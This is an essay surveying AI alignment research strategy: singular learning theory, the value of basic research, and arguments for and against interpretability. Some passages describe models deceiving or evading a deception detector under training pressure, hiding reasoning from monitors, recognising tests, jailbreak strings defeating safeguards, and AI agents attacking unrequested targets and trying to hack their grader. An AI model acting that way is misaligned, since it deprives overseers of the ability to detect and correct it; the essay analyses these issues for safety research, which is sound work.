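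The neural tangent kernel is the more mathematically settled of the two. Sutherland (2024), in *Neural Tangent Kernels*, states that a very wide network, set up in the right way and trained in small steps to reduce its squared error, becomes equivalent to kernel regression. This older method predicts the answer for a new input from the training examples most similar to it. The kernel measures that similarity, and here it depends only on the network's architecture.

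This happens because each weight in a very wide network barely has to move. The network's output f for an input x then stays close to a straight-line approximation around the starting weights w₀:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + ∇f(x, w₀) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f lists how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. Two inputs count as similar when the same weights affect both outputs in the same way, which gives the kernel K(x, x′) = ∇f(x, w₀) · ∇f(x′, w₀). Since the kernel stays fixed during training, mathematicians can calculate in advance what the network will learn. But such a network keeps roughly the internal features it had at random initialisation, while real networks develop new ones.

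Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed before the rise of deep learning, allows for different kinds of solution. Timaeus, a nonprofit, applies it to AI alignment. The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, a podcast interview with two of Timaeus's founders, gives the core premise that training data determines the geometry of the loss landscape. Each point in this landscape is a possible setting of the network's weights, and the height at that point is the network's error, or loss. Training moves downhill. In a neural network, the low ground is flat in many directions because many changes to the weights leave the network's behaviour the same.

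A number called the learning coefficient, λ, measures this flatness. A low λ means that a solution is flatter and, in effect, simpler. For n training examples, the theory scores each region of the landscape by

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the average loss at the region's lowest point, and a learner favours the region with the lowest F. The first part of the formula penalises error, and the second penalises complexity.

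The robot described earlier practises fetching a red cup from beside a window. "Go to the window" and "go to the cup" have the same loss as long as the cup never moves. If the window rule is simpler, with λ = 10 against 30 for the cup rule, the learner prefers the window rule, and more practice in the same rooms strengthens that preference. If the cup stands elsewhere in 1% of the rooms and each failure there adds 1 to the loss, the window rule's average loss rises by 0.01. The learner then prefers the cup rule once 0.01n exceeds 20 log n, which takes about 20,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, the robot would still head for the window.

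### From the theory to a safer model

The numbers in the robot example are invented, but it illustrates the approach Timaeus has in mind. Timaeus wants to explain how training data produces a model's behaviour by linking patterns in the data to the shape of the landscape, the stages of training and the algorithms that the finished network runs. Researchers would estimate the learning coefficient during training and look for sudden changes, which suggest that a new solution has taken over. They would then work out which examples caused them. With that knowledge, developers could change the data or intervene at the right stage so that the model learns the goal they intended.

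Parts of this already exist. Timaeus' *Latest News* mentions a version, based on the theory, of influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour. It also lists a January 2026 paper by Elliott and colleagues, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, which applies the approach to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from reward. This matters for safety because many people expect wrong goals to come from reward.

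The measurements are a weak point. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Charbel-Raphaël, describes the theory's measures of complexity as pretty robust, which a reader called overstated. The best evidence in the discussion came from small networks that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Researchers know which algorithms these networks use, and the estimated coefficient matched the algorithms' complexity very closely. For large models, one commenter objected that a paper offered in support covered only networks whose layers do only linear arithmetic, and that the results for more realistic networks were promising but not yet robust. The same commenter wanted a clearer account of how the theory relates to ordinary training. The formula above describes an idealised learner that considers all possible settings of the weights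 at once, whereas real training adjusts a single setting step by step to reduce error.

Timaeus's leaders have described a further gap. In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute founded a nonprofit then called Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). The nonprofit, now named Resolution, said in its founding statement that singular learning theory might provide the knobs, meaning when to intervene in training, but not the settings, meaning what the model ought to do. For the settings it looks to scalable oversight, a family of methods that use AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. The right setting is obvious in the robot's case, because everyone knows that the owner wants the cup, but it is much less obvious when a system proposes a plan that no human fully understands.

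Resolution says in its statement that a very complete theory of deep learning would make some alignment problems trivial, because developers could rule out certain outcomes from the training data and procedure alone. Resolution doesn't expect to get that far, but thinks a better partial understanding could improve the later stages of training in the near term. It also observes that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at the scale of the leading models.

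Giving developers better control over what a model learns is a real path to impact, mainly by reducing goal misgeneralization. This is far more specific than the claim that understanding networks will make them safe, but it is also narrower. Such control would do little about a user who asks for help with a weapon, and a malicious developer could use it to instil harmful goals.

### Theory or interpretability first

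A commenter separately disputed Ngo's claim that interpretability was the best route to a principled understanding, and wanted more work on theories such as the neural tangent kernel. The commenter argued that if researchers want a theory of deep learning, they should try to build one rather than hope that it emerges from interpretability. In the commenter's view, interpretability mostly collects data points, and without a provisional theory nobody can tell which of them are surprising. If the kernel explained 80% of a model's behaviour, for instance, interpretability researchers could concentrate on the other 20%.

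Ngo denied that this was more direct. A grand theory of deep learning has to connect networks to the real world they learn about, and he thought the kernel could contribute little to that. Older statistical theory had, if anything, led people away from expecting deep networks to succeed. He was more hopeful about theories that trace the success of networks to regularities in the world, such as complicated things being made of simpler parts.

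A network trained only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello gave the dispute a concrete case. Researchers used probes to find that the network tracked the state of the board, and when they altered this internal record, its choice of moves changed accordingly. The neural tangent kernel can't explain this, because it describes neurons that hardly change from their random starting state, and a random neuron would almost never happen to track an Othello board. Interpretability research had therefore found the kind of anomaly that the commenter wanted it to look for. Interpreting the anomaly proved harder, and later work suggested that the network relied on a collection of heuristics rather than a single clean algorithm.

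Ngo then asked whether the kernel had ever explained why a language model can do one real task and not another. The commenter knew of no such explanation, but knew of none from other theories or most interpretability either, and could at least name a calculation, not yet done, that might supply one. A supporter of singular learning theory said it explains why huge networks don't just memorise their data, and the commenter replied that most candidate theories explain that too.

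Even people who favour open-ended research disagree about what it is for. Shah, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, commented on the same essay that he liked principled understanding but wouldn't do basic research on interpretability to get it. He valued interpretability for the new tools it might produce. If he is right, Ngo's main reason for recommending interpretability supports theory instead.

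*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, an April 2026 post, concedes that parts of the work on infinitely wide and deep networks are much more interesting than its author had thought. That work has also produced a practical method for finding good training settings on a small network and reusing them on a large one. One reader who looked into the method thought it would be useful for training networks but couldn't see how it would lead to any understanding relevant to safety.

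### Three attempts to count

Governments have had to decide how much to spend on research without a practical aim. Between 1965 and 1976, three American studies tried to measure what such research had contributed.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969) reports on a study that the Defense Department began in 1965. The study covered 20 weapons and other major pieces of military equipment. Teams of specialists compared each with the older equipment it replaced and traced the new technology back to 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. Only two events (about 0.3%) came from undirected research, which is done to expand knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem, while 61% were aimed at the needs of a specific system.

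The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's basic research, sponsored a 1968 study called TRACES. It traced the origins of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and magnetic ferrites, a class of materials used in early computer memory. The history of ferrites began with chemistry from 1895, peaked in the 1930s and ended with the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s. About 70% of the 341 events in the five histories were research without a practical mission.

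Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two medical scientists, published the third study in 1976. They asked physicians to choose the ten most important advances in heart and lung medicine of the previous 30 years, then worked with consultants to identify 529 key articles behind those advances. Of these articles, 41% reported research that had no clinical aim at the time.

| Study | Starting point | How far back | Share without a practical aim |
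|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 20 military systems | To the end of the Second World War | 0.3% of 710 events |
| TRACES | 5 innovations | To the 19th century in some cases | About 70% of 341 events |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 medical advances | No fixed limit | 41% of 529 articles |

Much of the gap comes from how far back each study looked. The Defense Department's own report says directed basic research took about nine years to reach a system, while some undirected research took 20 or more. For a missile designed in 1962, Hindsight's window covered only the previous 17 years, so the slower research had little chance of appearing. In TRACES, research without a mission was most common between 20 and 30 years before the innovation.

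The choice of cases mattered too. Hindsight's teams counted only what was new since the previous model, which excluded anything both generations of equipment relied on, such as Maxwell's equations. A new torpedo differs from an old one mainly in its engineering. *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's summary of the study in *Science*, attributes the improvements largely to the combined effect of many separate innovations. TRACES started instead from innovations with deep scientific roots.

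The studies' results may also depend on how they classified events. Pirtle and Moore (2019), in *Where Does Innovation Come From?*, point out that TRACES used a separate team to classify the events for each innovation, with less complete rules than Hindsight's, and may have counted too many as research without a mission. Hindsight counted an idea as an event only if it went on to engineering, so it may have missed some contributions. Pirtle and Moore think the two studies might agree if the same people had classified everything in the same way. The Defense Department also cautioned that Hindsight had not examined the role of basic science, which among other things educates the people who later become inventors.

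These counts offer Ngo some support, since useful things often depend on research done without a practical aim. But all three studies started with successes and worked backward. Suppose scientists carry out 1,000 projects without a practical aim and 100 with one, and 70 of the first group and 30 of the second contribute to something useful. A historian who starts from the useful things will credit 70% of the contributions to research without a practical aim, even though only 7% of those projects contributed, compared with 30% of the projects that had one.

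Faraday and Turing are a biased sample of basic science, because people remember them for what came of their work. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in an invisible fluid that filled space. The idea was deep and the phenomena were fascinating, and able physicists worked on it for years, but the fluid did not exist. The theory did prompt the first systematic tables of knots, which were useful to mathematicians but didn't help anyone understand atoms. Estimating the odds that a theory of deep learning will succeed would require counting failures like Thomson's as well as successes like Faraday's, and nobody has a good list of the failures.

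### What to fund and what to work on

A society can accept poor odds on each project because it can fund many at once, it benefits no matter who makes the discovery, and much of what it learns will be useful for other purposes. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one such portfolio, with £27 million in total funding. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* concludes only that some fundamental research is necessary, and explicitly does not rank it above coordination, politics or simple testing. The historical record is good enough to support this modest conclusion.

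It gives much less support to a researcher who has one career and expects a deadline. Resolution says that superintelligence may arrive within a few years. If research on neural networks took as long to reach practice as the research in Hindsight, even directed research would arrive too late, and a researcher who expected that deadline would do better to choose work that could be used sooner.

Defenders can answer that machine learning moves faster than missile design. Experiments take days, and a company can change its training procedure without building a factory. Resolution is also relying on AI to do much of the research, encouraged by recent progress in automated coding and mathematics. Its founders argue that theory makes this automation safer, because either a proof or an experiment can then expose a false result. They admit that they aren't confident it will work in time. Timaeus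 had already spread its projects so that some would produce useful results sooner than others, which is sensible for an organisation but difficult for one person.

Whether to pursue basic science can also depend on a researcher's own skills. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on singular learning theory for alignment, and he might have been no better than average at testing chatbots. The same choice would be hard to defend on Ngo's argument alone for a good engineer with no particular interest in geometry.

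The grantmaker where Dewey assessed HRAD, now called Coefficient Giving, is funding theory on a large scale. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the money is for making progress towards higher-confidence alignment or for finding evidence and obstacles. Learning that a whole approach has failed is useful to a funder, but the people who spent five years on it may have no time left to try another.

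## The case for interpretability as a general-purpose tool

Shah values interpretability for the new tools it might produce. A way to read or edit a network's activity could be useful even if nobody ever found a theory of deep learning that explained why training works. Supporters also expect the same tools to help against many failure modes.

Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) lists 19 arguments he had heard for why interpretability matters. Nanda was then an interpretability researcher at Anthropic but stressed that the opinions were his own. He wrote the post in one to three hours and warned that some of the arguments overlap. Most of the 19 fall into five groups.

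| Purpose | Nanda's arguments |
|---|---|
| Audit a model | Check a finished model for bad goals; check it only for deception; check during training, so that stopping is cheap; have trusted AIs inspect stronger ones |
| Improve training | Reward a model for having the right reasons; inspect AIs that help to supervise other AIs; add a tool's verdict to the training score; notice bad goals early and intervene |
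| Predict future systems | Find principles that also hold for larger models; foresee sudden jumps in ability; look for real examples of the failures people fear |
| Help people coordinate | Let rival developers check each other's systems; make inspection a normal step before release; give regulators something to enforce |
| Change research | Speed up other alignment work; spread knowledge of how models fail; make people notice how little they understand; trust that understanding must help somehow |

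The remaining argument, called microscope AI, is that people could train a model on a hard task, learn how it does the task, and then do the task themselves without ever deploying the model. The post also includes a proposal, credited to Tao Lin, to train models to behave in ways that have short explanations.

The last argument in the table is the simplest version of the claim that interpretability is broadly relevant. Nanda phrases it as "do we even need a theory of impact?" It came 15th out of 19 when a small discussion group rated the arguments. The group rated faster alignment research first, checking for deception second, and cooperation between rival developers last. Nanda described the ratings as off-the-cuff.

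### What each path would need

Checking for deception requires the least understanding. Suppose researchers find a pattern in a model's activity that appears when the model asserts something it represents as false. Before release, auditors could run the model through thousands of realistic tasks, examine each case where the pattern appears, and hold the model back if it was misleading people. They would need only one such pattern, provided it was reliable. Nanda thinks they might find one by looking at more or less random parts of a network, and he offers this path in case interpretability turns out to be harder than he hopes. A full audit would require something close to complete reverse engineering, because it has to show that nothing important is wrong.

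Putting an interpretability tool into training is harder in another way. A developer could train the model to reduce

task error + β × deception score

where the tool supplies the deception score and β sets how much it counts. Training can lower the score by making the model honest, or by making it deceive in some way the tool doesn't detect. Nobody has to understand the model in detail, but the tool has to stay accurate while training pushes against it. Nanda's list includes an ambitious version, in which the tool is too good to fool, and a modest one, in which fooling it is costly enough that training tends to find honest solutions first.

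The discussion group disagreed about this. Nanda doubted that any tool would survive the pressure, but he was optimistic about auditing finished models, because a model ordinarily gets no feedback on how its thoughts are represented. If aliens were reading his mind, he wrote, he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts that their tools would miss. Others thought that a model that expected an audit could learn to act from habit, without thinking deceptively at the time. They preferred to use the tool during training, because a model presumably has to deceive clumsily before it can deceive well, and the tool could catch it at that stage.

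To predict what abilities models will gain, researchers need to understand mechanisms as well as single features. Nanda's example is the induction head, a small mechanism in language models that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts whatever came after it. In a story about Captain Okafor, it helps the model write "Okafor" after the second "Captain". Induction heads form quite suddenly in training, which suggests that models may gain other abilities suddenly too. If researchers knew which signs came before a dangerous ability, a developer could watch for them and pause training to run tests. Researchers would first have to explain how several parts of a model work together, and the explanation would have to hold for larger models that nobody has built yet.

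Regulators need results that hold up when challenged. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that conceals its goals. An independent inspector then has to follow a standard procedure, apply a threshold, and defend the result against the company's experts. The method's error rate has to be known, and companies must not be able to train a model to pass while it still conceals its goals, but the method doesn't have to explain the whole model. If the method works, the law restrains the least careful developers, whom voluntary inspection would miss.

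One good example might be enough to change research culture. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, uses an analogy with bridges. Someone who had only seen bridges made by piling up wood might not worry about building a bigger one. After watching an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice if nobody had analysed the next one. Similarly, a thorough explanation of how one small model works could lead staff and customers to ask why there was none for a powerful new model, and companies might then spend more on understanding their models. *Impact stories for model internals* raises the opposite possibility, that progress in interpretability gives people a false sense of security.

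### Amodei's brain scan

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the most prominent statement of the broad claim in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He traces many of AI's risks to a single cause, that nobody can see how the systems work. Developers struggle to rule out harmful goals because they can't see what a model's goals are. They discover jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, only by trying them, but might be able to block them all systematically if they could see inside the model. He extends the argument to mortgage lending, where the law requires reasons for a decision, and to whether an AI could be sentient, since its own reports may only reflect its training.

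Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would find tendencies to lie or seek power, flaws in safeguards, and much else. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix any problems, and scan it again.

The argument for interpretability is strongest for hidden goals. Amodei compares asking a model whether it is deceptive to asking people whether they are terrorists. Opacity is a smaller part of the misuse problem. A developer might scan a model and find knowledge of how to make a weapon, but if the developer publishes the weights anyway, users can remove the safeguards. A government that wanted an obedient AI for surveillance would presumably welcome better interpretability tools.

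Amodei admits that even if researchers knew every concept and circuit in a model, one could still ask "So what?" Anthropic had begun to answer that question with practice audits, in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it.

The essay also stated Anthropic's goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This was considerably more ambitious than Amodei's forecast. He bet strongly that a reliable scan would exist within 5 to 10 years, which means 2030 at the earliest. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so the team had found perhaps 3% of them.

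A dated goal is much easier to hold someone to than a promise that understanding will help. But "most model problems" is hard to measure, because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. Auditors who found 90 of 100 planted flaws would know their success rate only for planted flaws. Their rate for flaws that arise in ordinary training could be much lower, especially for kinds nobody thought to plant. A related uncertainty made Amodei cautious about legislation, since it wasn't yet clear what a law should require companies to do with such scans. He proposed that companies disclose how they use interpretability.

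A few months earlier, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) had described a similar range of uses in more measured terms. They hoped to monitor AI systems, modify them, predict their behaviour, improve them and extract knowledge from them. The group, which included Nanda and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, thought the field still had much work to do.

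In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gave interpretability a more definite role as one of four defences against AI systems that act on harmful aims of their own, alongside better training, monitoring models in use, and coordination through industry and law. He thinks its unique value is that it could let developers work out what a model would do in a situation they can't stage. He compares this to looking inside a watch that ticks normally today and seeing a weakness that makes it likely to break next month. This is a demanding use, since seeing the weakness requires knowing how the parts of the watch work together. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again named the ability to look inside a model as one of the things needed to control it.

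Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts, but over the previous year moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading what they write. Another is that the company has real incidents of bad behaviour to investigate. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, and his team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams still expect interpretability to have many uses.

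### One instrument for many jobs

A defender of interpretability can argue that a way of seeing inside neural networks will be as versatile as the microscope. Botanists, doctors and metallurgists all found uses for the microscope, so it would have been a mistake to judge it by whether it could cure a particular disease.

The history of the microscope supports this, but each use of the microscope also required other advances. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria in 1676. Robert Koch announced the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882, after he had found a stain that made it visible and a way to grow it outside the body. He could not have done this without a microscope, but for most of the two centuries in between, seeing bacteria did very little for patients. Amodei expects AI as capable as a country of geniuses within a few years, so even a 20-year delay would be too long.

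Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested this versatility more directly. They chose individual neurons, the basic units of a network, by what activated them and what they added to the output, then tried them on several tasks. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. For detecting harmful text, they generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

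This suggests that a developer who has examples of what they are looking for should often use a specialised tool. General tools are more valuable when there are no examples, as with a failure nobody has seen before. Such failures are a large part of what people worry about, which is a good reason to develop general tools, though a narrower one than the microscope comparison implies.

The comparison also leaves open whether the many uses relate to safety. Christopher Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends the field by arguing that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques. "Always" is too strong, as Thomson's vortex atoms show, but Potts lists several improvements that came from studying networks, including a leading image classifier in 2013 and, more recently, language model designs that draw on induction heads. These made AI more capable.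 On safety, Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story, and he advised the field to diversify into other subjects. Anthropic has since used interpretability in audits before release, so his verdict may already be somewhat out of date. But his examples show that a tool this general will help people build stronger models as well as safer ones.

### Tools that lead to other tools

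A separate defence is that researchers will build later safety methods on the ability to inspect and edit models. On this view, early interpretability tools can be useful even if they don't prevent any failures themselves.

Natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into ordinary sentences, are a good example. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train them from two copies of the model being studied. The first copy learns to describe a list of activations in words, and the second learns to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. A description that leaves out too much leads to a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative ones. Auditors can read these descriptions as text, unlike the features an SAE finds. Anthropic used the method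 in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked these cases with other methods.

Inspecting a model can also reveal faults in other safety methods. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out a cyberattack. Shone and Dunlap examined several models after unlearning and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who learned this could choose a different safeguard before publishing a model's weights. This is a fairly complete explanation of how inspection could reduce misuse.

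Researchers can't tell beforehand which tools will support later ones. SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed unreadable. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

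Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, much of the work on SAEs went into solving a problem that mostly didn't exist. Some of that work would still be useful, because its methods for steering models and automatically describing their parts also work on neurons. A supporter can reasonably reply that research often goes this way, but as with basic science, that argument is more useful to a funder who can back several tools than to a researcher who has to choose one.

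### Whether many weak paths make a strong one

Charbel-Raphaël attacked Nanda's list at length, and Nanda largely agreed with the replies by Ngo and Shah. In a later review of the list, Nanda wrote that he went back and forth on how much researchers should think about impact day to day, but he thought it better to have many paths to impact in mind than to be "carefully back-chaining from a specific and fragile theory of change".

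Some invented numbers show when this works. Suppose each of the 19 paths has a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86%. Now suppose that every path depends on the same premise, which has probability s, and that each path still has a 10% chance overall. The chance that at least one succeeds becomes

s × [1 − (1 − 0.1/s)¹⁹]

This is about 49% if the premise has a 50% chance of being true, and about 20% if it has a 20% chance. It can never exceed s, the premise's chance of being true, however many paths the list includes.

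But a claim of broad relevance needs many of the paths to succeed, because they prevent different failures. If 19 independent paths each have a 10% chance, the chance that ten or more succeed is about four in a million. If the paths instead all depend on one premise that has a 20% chance of being true, and each has a 50% chance of succeeding if it is, the chance that ten or more succeed is 10%. Independence therefore makes interpretability likely to do some good but very unlikely to help with nearly everything. To defend both claims, a supporter would need paths that are each likely to succeed.

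Most of the ways interpretability could improve safety seem to assume that people can divide a network into parts they understand, and that those parts explain what it does. Sharkey and colleagues observe that networks don't divide neatly along the lines of their architecture. Cammarata is more hopeful and thinks people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. But people would still have to explain how those neurons act together. A few ways interpretability could help don't depend on dividing a network into understandable parts. A detector for deception can work without much understanding of the network, and a public failure to explain a powerful model might persuade people to be careful.

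The paths also depend on having enough time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that AI systems that help build their successors could advance faster than people's ability to understand them. This would hinder complete audits most, because they need the most research.

Another method can also produce the expected benefit before interpretability does. In 2025 Amodei thought interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that could make a slowdown possible. When he called for slower progress in September 2026, he gave two reasons: the speed of recent advances and an incident involving OpenAI. In that incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. The behaviour that alarmed him was visible without looking inside the models.

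Independence between interpretability and other safety methods is more useful. Suppose that behavioural tests miss one dangerous model in ten and an interpretability audit misses half. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together miss only one in twenty, so adding the weaker method halves the risk. The post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) disputes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but an audit can reduce risk without being highly reliable. Potts would make a similar bet if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks. He would rely mainly on a massive amount of adversarial testing and invest in interpretability for when those tests began to fail.

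This works only if the audit's mistakes remain unrelated to those of training and testing. Amodei therefore recommends that developers treat interpretability like a hidden exam and be very hesitant to train important models on its results. He also warns that checking a model too often and adjusting the training each time gradually leaks the exam's answers. A developer who follows this advice has to give up some of Nanda's paths, since a tool used in the training score can no longer serve as an independent check.

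## The case for naming the failure first

Charbel-Raphaël once gave a talk on the ways AI could cause a disaster and followed it with a presentation on interpretability. A listener said they didn't understand the point of the second part. He struggled to answer, although he taught courses on AI safety and had steered many of his students into interpretability.

In his 2023 essay, he recommended that researchers start with a particular risk, work out what would reduce it, and only then pick a method. They would have to compare interpretability with other methods for each job on Nanda's list, and he expected another method to be better nearly every time.

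### Other ways to do the same job

Nanda hoped that interpretability would help people foresee sudden jumps in ability, like the one that comes with induction heads. Charbel-Raphaël pointed out that developers can see that jump without looking inside the model. They can ask it to copy a random string at regular points in training and see when it starts to succeed. Interpretability adds only that induction heads appear at the same time. He asked for a case where researchers had looked inside a model before they found the surprising behaviour, and he knew of none.

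He preferred to study deception with adversarial prompts, small models deliberately trained to deceive, and monitoring of the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He thought the first AI systems able to plan something as complicated as a takeover would have to write out much of the plan, where people could read it.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped introduce the term "deceptive alignment", objected to this part. Charbel-Raphaël had quoted him on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability, but Hubinger thought the alternatives were even harder. He argued that developers don't learn how to discourage deception in a real model by studying it in a test model, and that a deceptive model doesn't have to write down its intentions in a legible form.

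Later evidence gives each of them some support. According to Charbel-Raphaël, the first major demonstrations of deception by AI systems came from prompts and behavioural tests. But Lindsey noted that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Behavioural methods have worked well for detecting deception that models barely hid, but Hubinger was worried about models that hide it well.

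Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, had made a more general complaint in 2016, that researchers called their models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant or why anybody wanted it. Someone refused a loan may want grounds for an appeal, while a doctor may want to know whether a model will still work at another hospital, and a method that helps one may be useless to the other. Lipton later described the field as having plenty of methods but no agreement on which problems they should solve. *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford researcher's commentary on a song that mocks two kinds of interpretability method, accepts that the field is still working out its true goals but denies that it is in worse shape than the rest of AI.

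Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a series of posts that judged interpretability as an engineer would, by whether people used it to solve real problems. He found little sign that they did. For example, the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion needed to filter out forbidden pictures. Their filter turned each new picture into a list of numbers, compared it with similar lists for banned concepts, and blocked the picture if the match was too close. This method was crude, but interpretability researchers had not produced a more convenient one.

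Casper also asked people to hold every kind of solution to the same standard. In 2023 researchers found a way to generate strings of text that broke the safeguards of leading chatbots, without interpreting anything inside the models. Charbel-Raphaël suspected that the safety community would have been wildly excited if interpretability researchers had done this by studying a model's internals. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper compared a large SAE study by Anthropic with predictions he had published beforehand, and concluded that the study fell short. A commenter who agreed with most of the post called one of its criticisms unfair, but granted that the team's safety claims were perhaps dubious.

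### What a finished tool would show

Charbel-Raphaël also doubted that one research programme could pursue so many aims at once, and would rather give each its own project. Amodei's advice to treat interpretability as a hidden exam supports him.

His larger complaint was that nobody could describe what success would look like. One candidate is enumerative safety, in which researchers list every feature in a model and look for the dangerous ones. He thought this was doomed because features aren't dangerous individually. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a model that helps people misuse guns or to one that spots them at an airport. A model's situational awareness probably includes features that represent the date and what its users need, and removing those would make it a worse assistant. Similarly, nitroglycerin is explosive but contains the same four elements as most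 of the amino acids in an egg.

He added that researchers had never properly defined "feature". A commenter answered that "gene" and "species" are fuzzy too, and that biologists learned a great deal by using these words, including how fuzzy they were. This is a good defence of continuing the research, but it is less helpful to an auditor who has to certify that a list of features is complete.

The other candidates also had problems. A team that could rewrite a leading model as readable code would also have learned how to improve it, perhaps dangerously fast. A map of the model's abilities might show that it can hack, but ordinary tests would show that too. Progress was slow even on small models. One well-known study explained how a small language model from 2019 chooses "Mary" over "John" as the next word in a certain kind of sentence. The explanation covers only that one word and leaves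 out why the choice was between those two names.

Charbel-Raphaël did make exceptions. He liked the idea of finding the part of a network that holds its goal and replacing the goal, which wouldn't require understanding the rest of the network. He was also somewhat hopeful about training models to behave well even when researchers disturb their internal activity.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the detailed explanation many researchers want may not exist. They regard a neural network as a complex system, like the weather, with a huge number of weakly interacting parts. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by following each molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and nobody would have needed a model that large if a paragraph could capture its behaviour. A summary keeps the general pattern but drops the odd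 cases, which are often where a system becomes dangerous.

They also describe a long series of disappointments. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced a model's decision. They often looked convincing, but they barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the trained network with random numbers, so they could hardly be showing what the network had learned. A DeepMind team spent months studying one task in a model with 70 billion weights, but the neurons they identified did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

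The argument from size is strongest against complete explanations. A commenter on Charbel-Raphaël's essay estimated that an adequate explanation of a model with a trillion weights could be at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model, so the explanation would still fill some 200,000 pages. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model has detected that it is being tested needs to answer only that question, and the answer may well be short.

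Hendrycks and Hiscott would keep looking inside models, but at patterns across many neurons instead of single neurons and circuits. They say this approach has helped make models forget dangerous knowledge, resist attacks and behave more honestly. This claim is also broad, but it ties each benefit to a separate task. They are less careful with labels in their newsletter, where they say that DeepMind gave mechanistic interpretability a lower priority. In the version on the AI Frontiers website, they say this only of SAEs, which were one part of that work.

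### From labelled features to detected deception

Suppose an SAE splits a model's activity into a million parts and an automatic system labels them. One label is "deception", and the developer announces that it can now tell whether its model deceives people.

The label must first be accurate for text beyond the examples that suggested it. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that when the researchers tried another collection of text, the same neuron responded to quite different sentences. Labels often fail at this step, but a developer can catch the failure by testing them on new text.

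The labelled parts must also account for nearly everything the model does, or the deception may lie in the remainder. Charbel-Raphaël noted in a later review of his essay that SAEs reconstructed only about 65% of the variation in a model's activity, and that a model running on the reconstruction would perform very poorly. Even a much better figure could be misleading. Suppose a model's loss is 3, and rises to 10 when researchers delete the activity they are trying to explain. An explanation that recovers 95% of the difference gives a loss of 3.35. Now suppose that loss L falls slowly with the computing power C used in training:

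L ∝ C^(−0.05)

A model with a loss of 3.35 would then need only about a ninth of the original computing power. On this measure, the explanation misses most of what training achieved. The explanation would have to recover about 99.8% of the difference to match a model trained with 90% of the computing power. These numbers are invented, but no published explanation of a large model comes close to that standard, so this step fails too.

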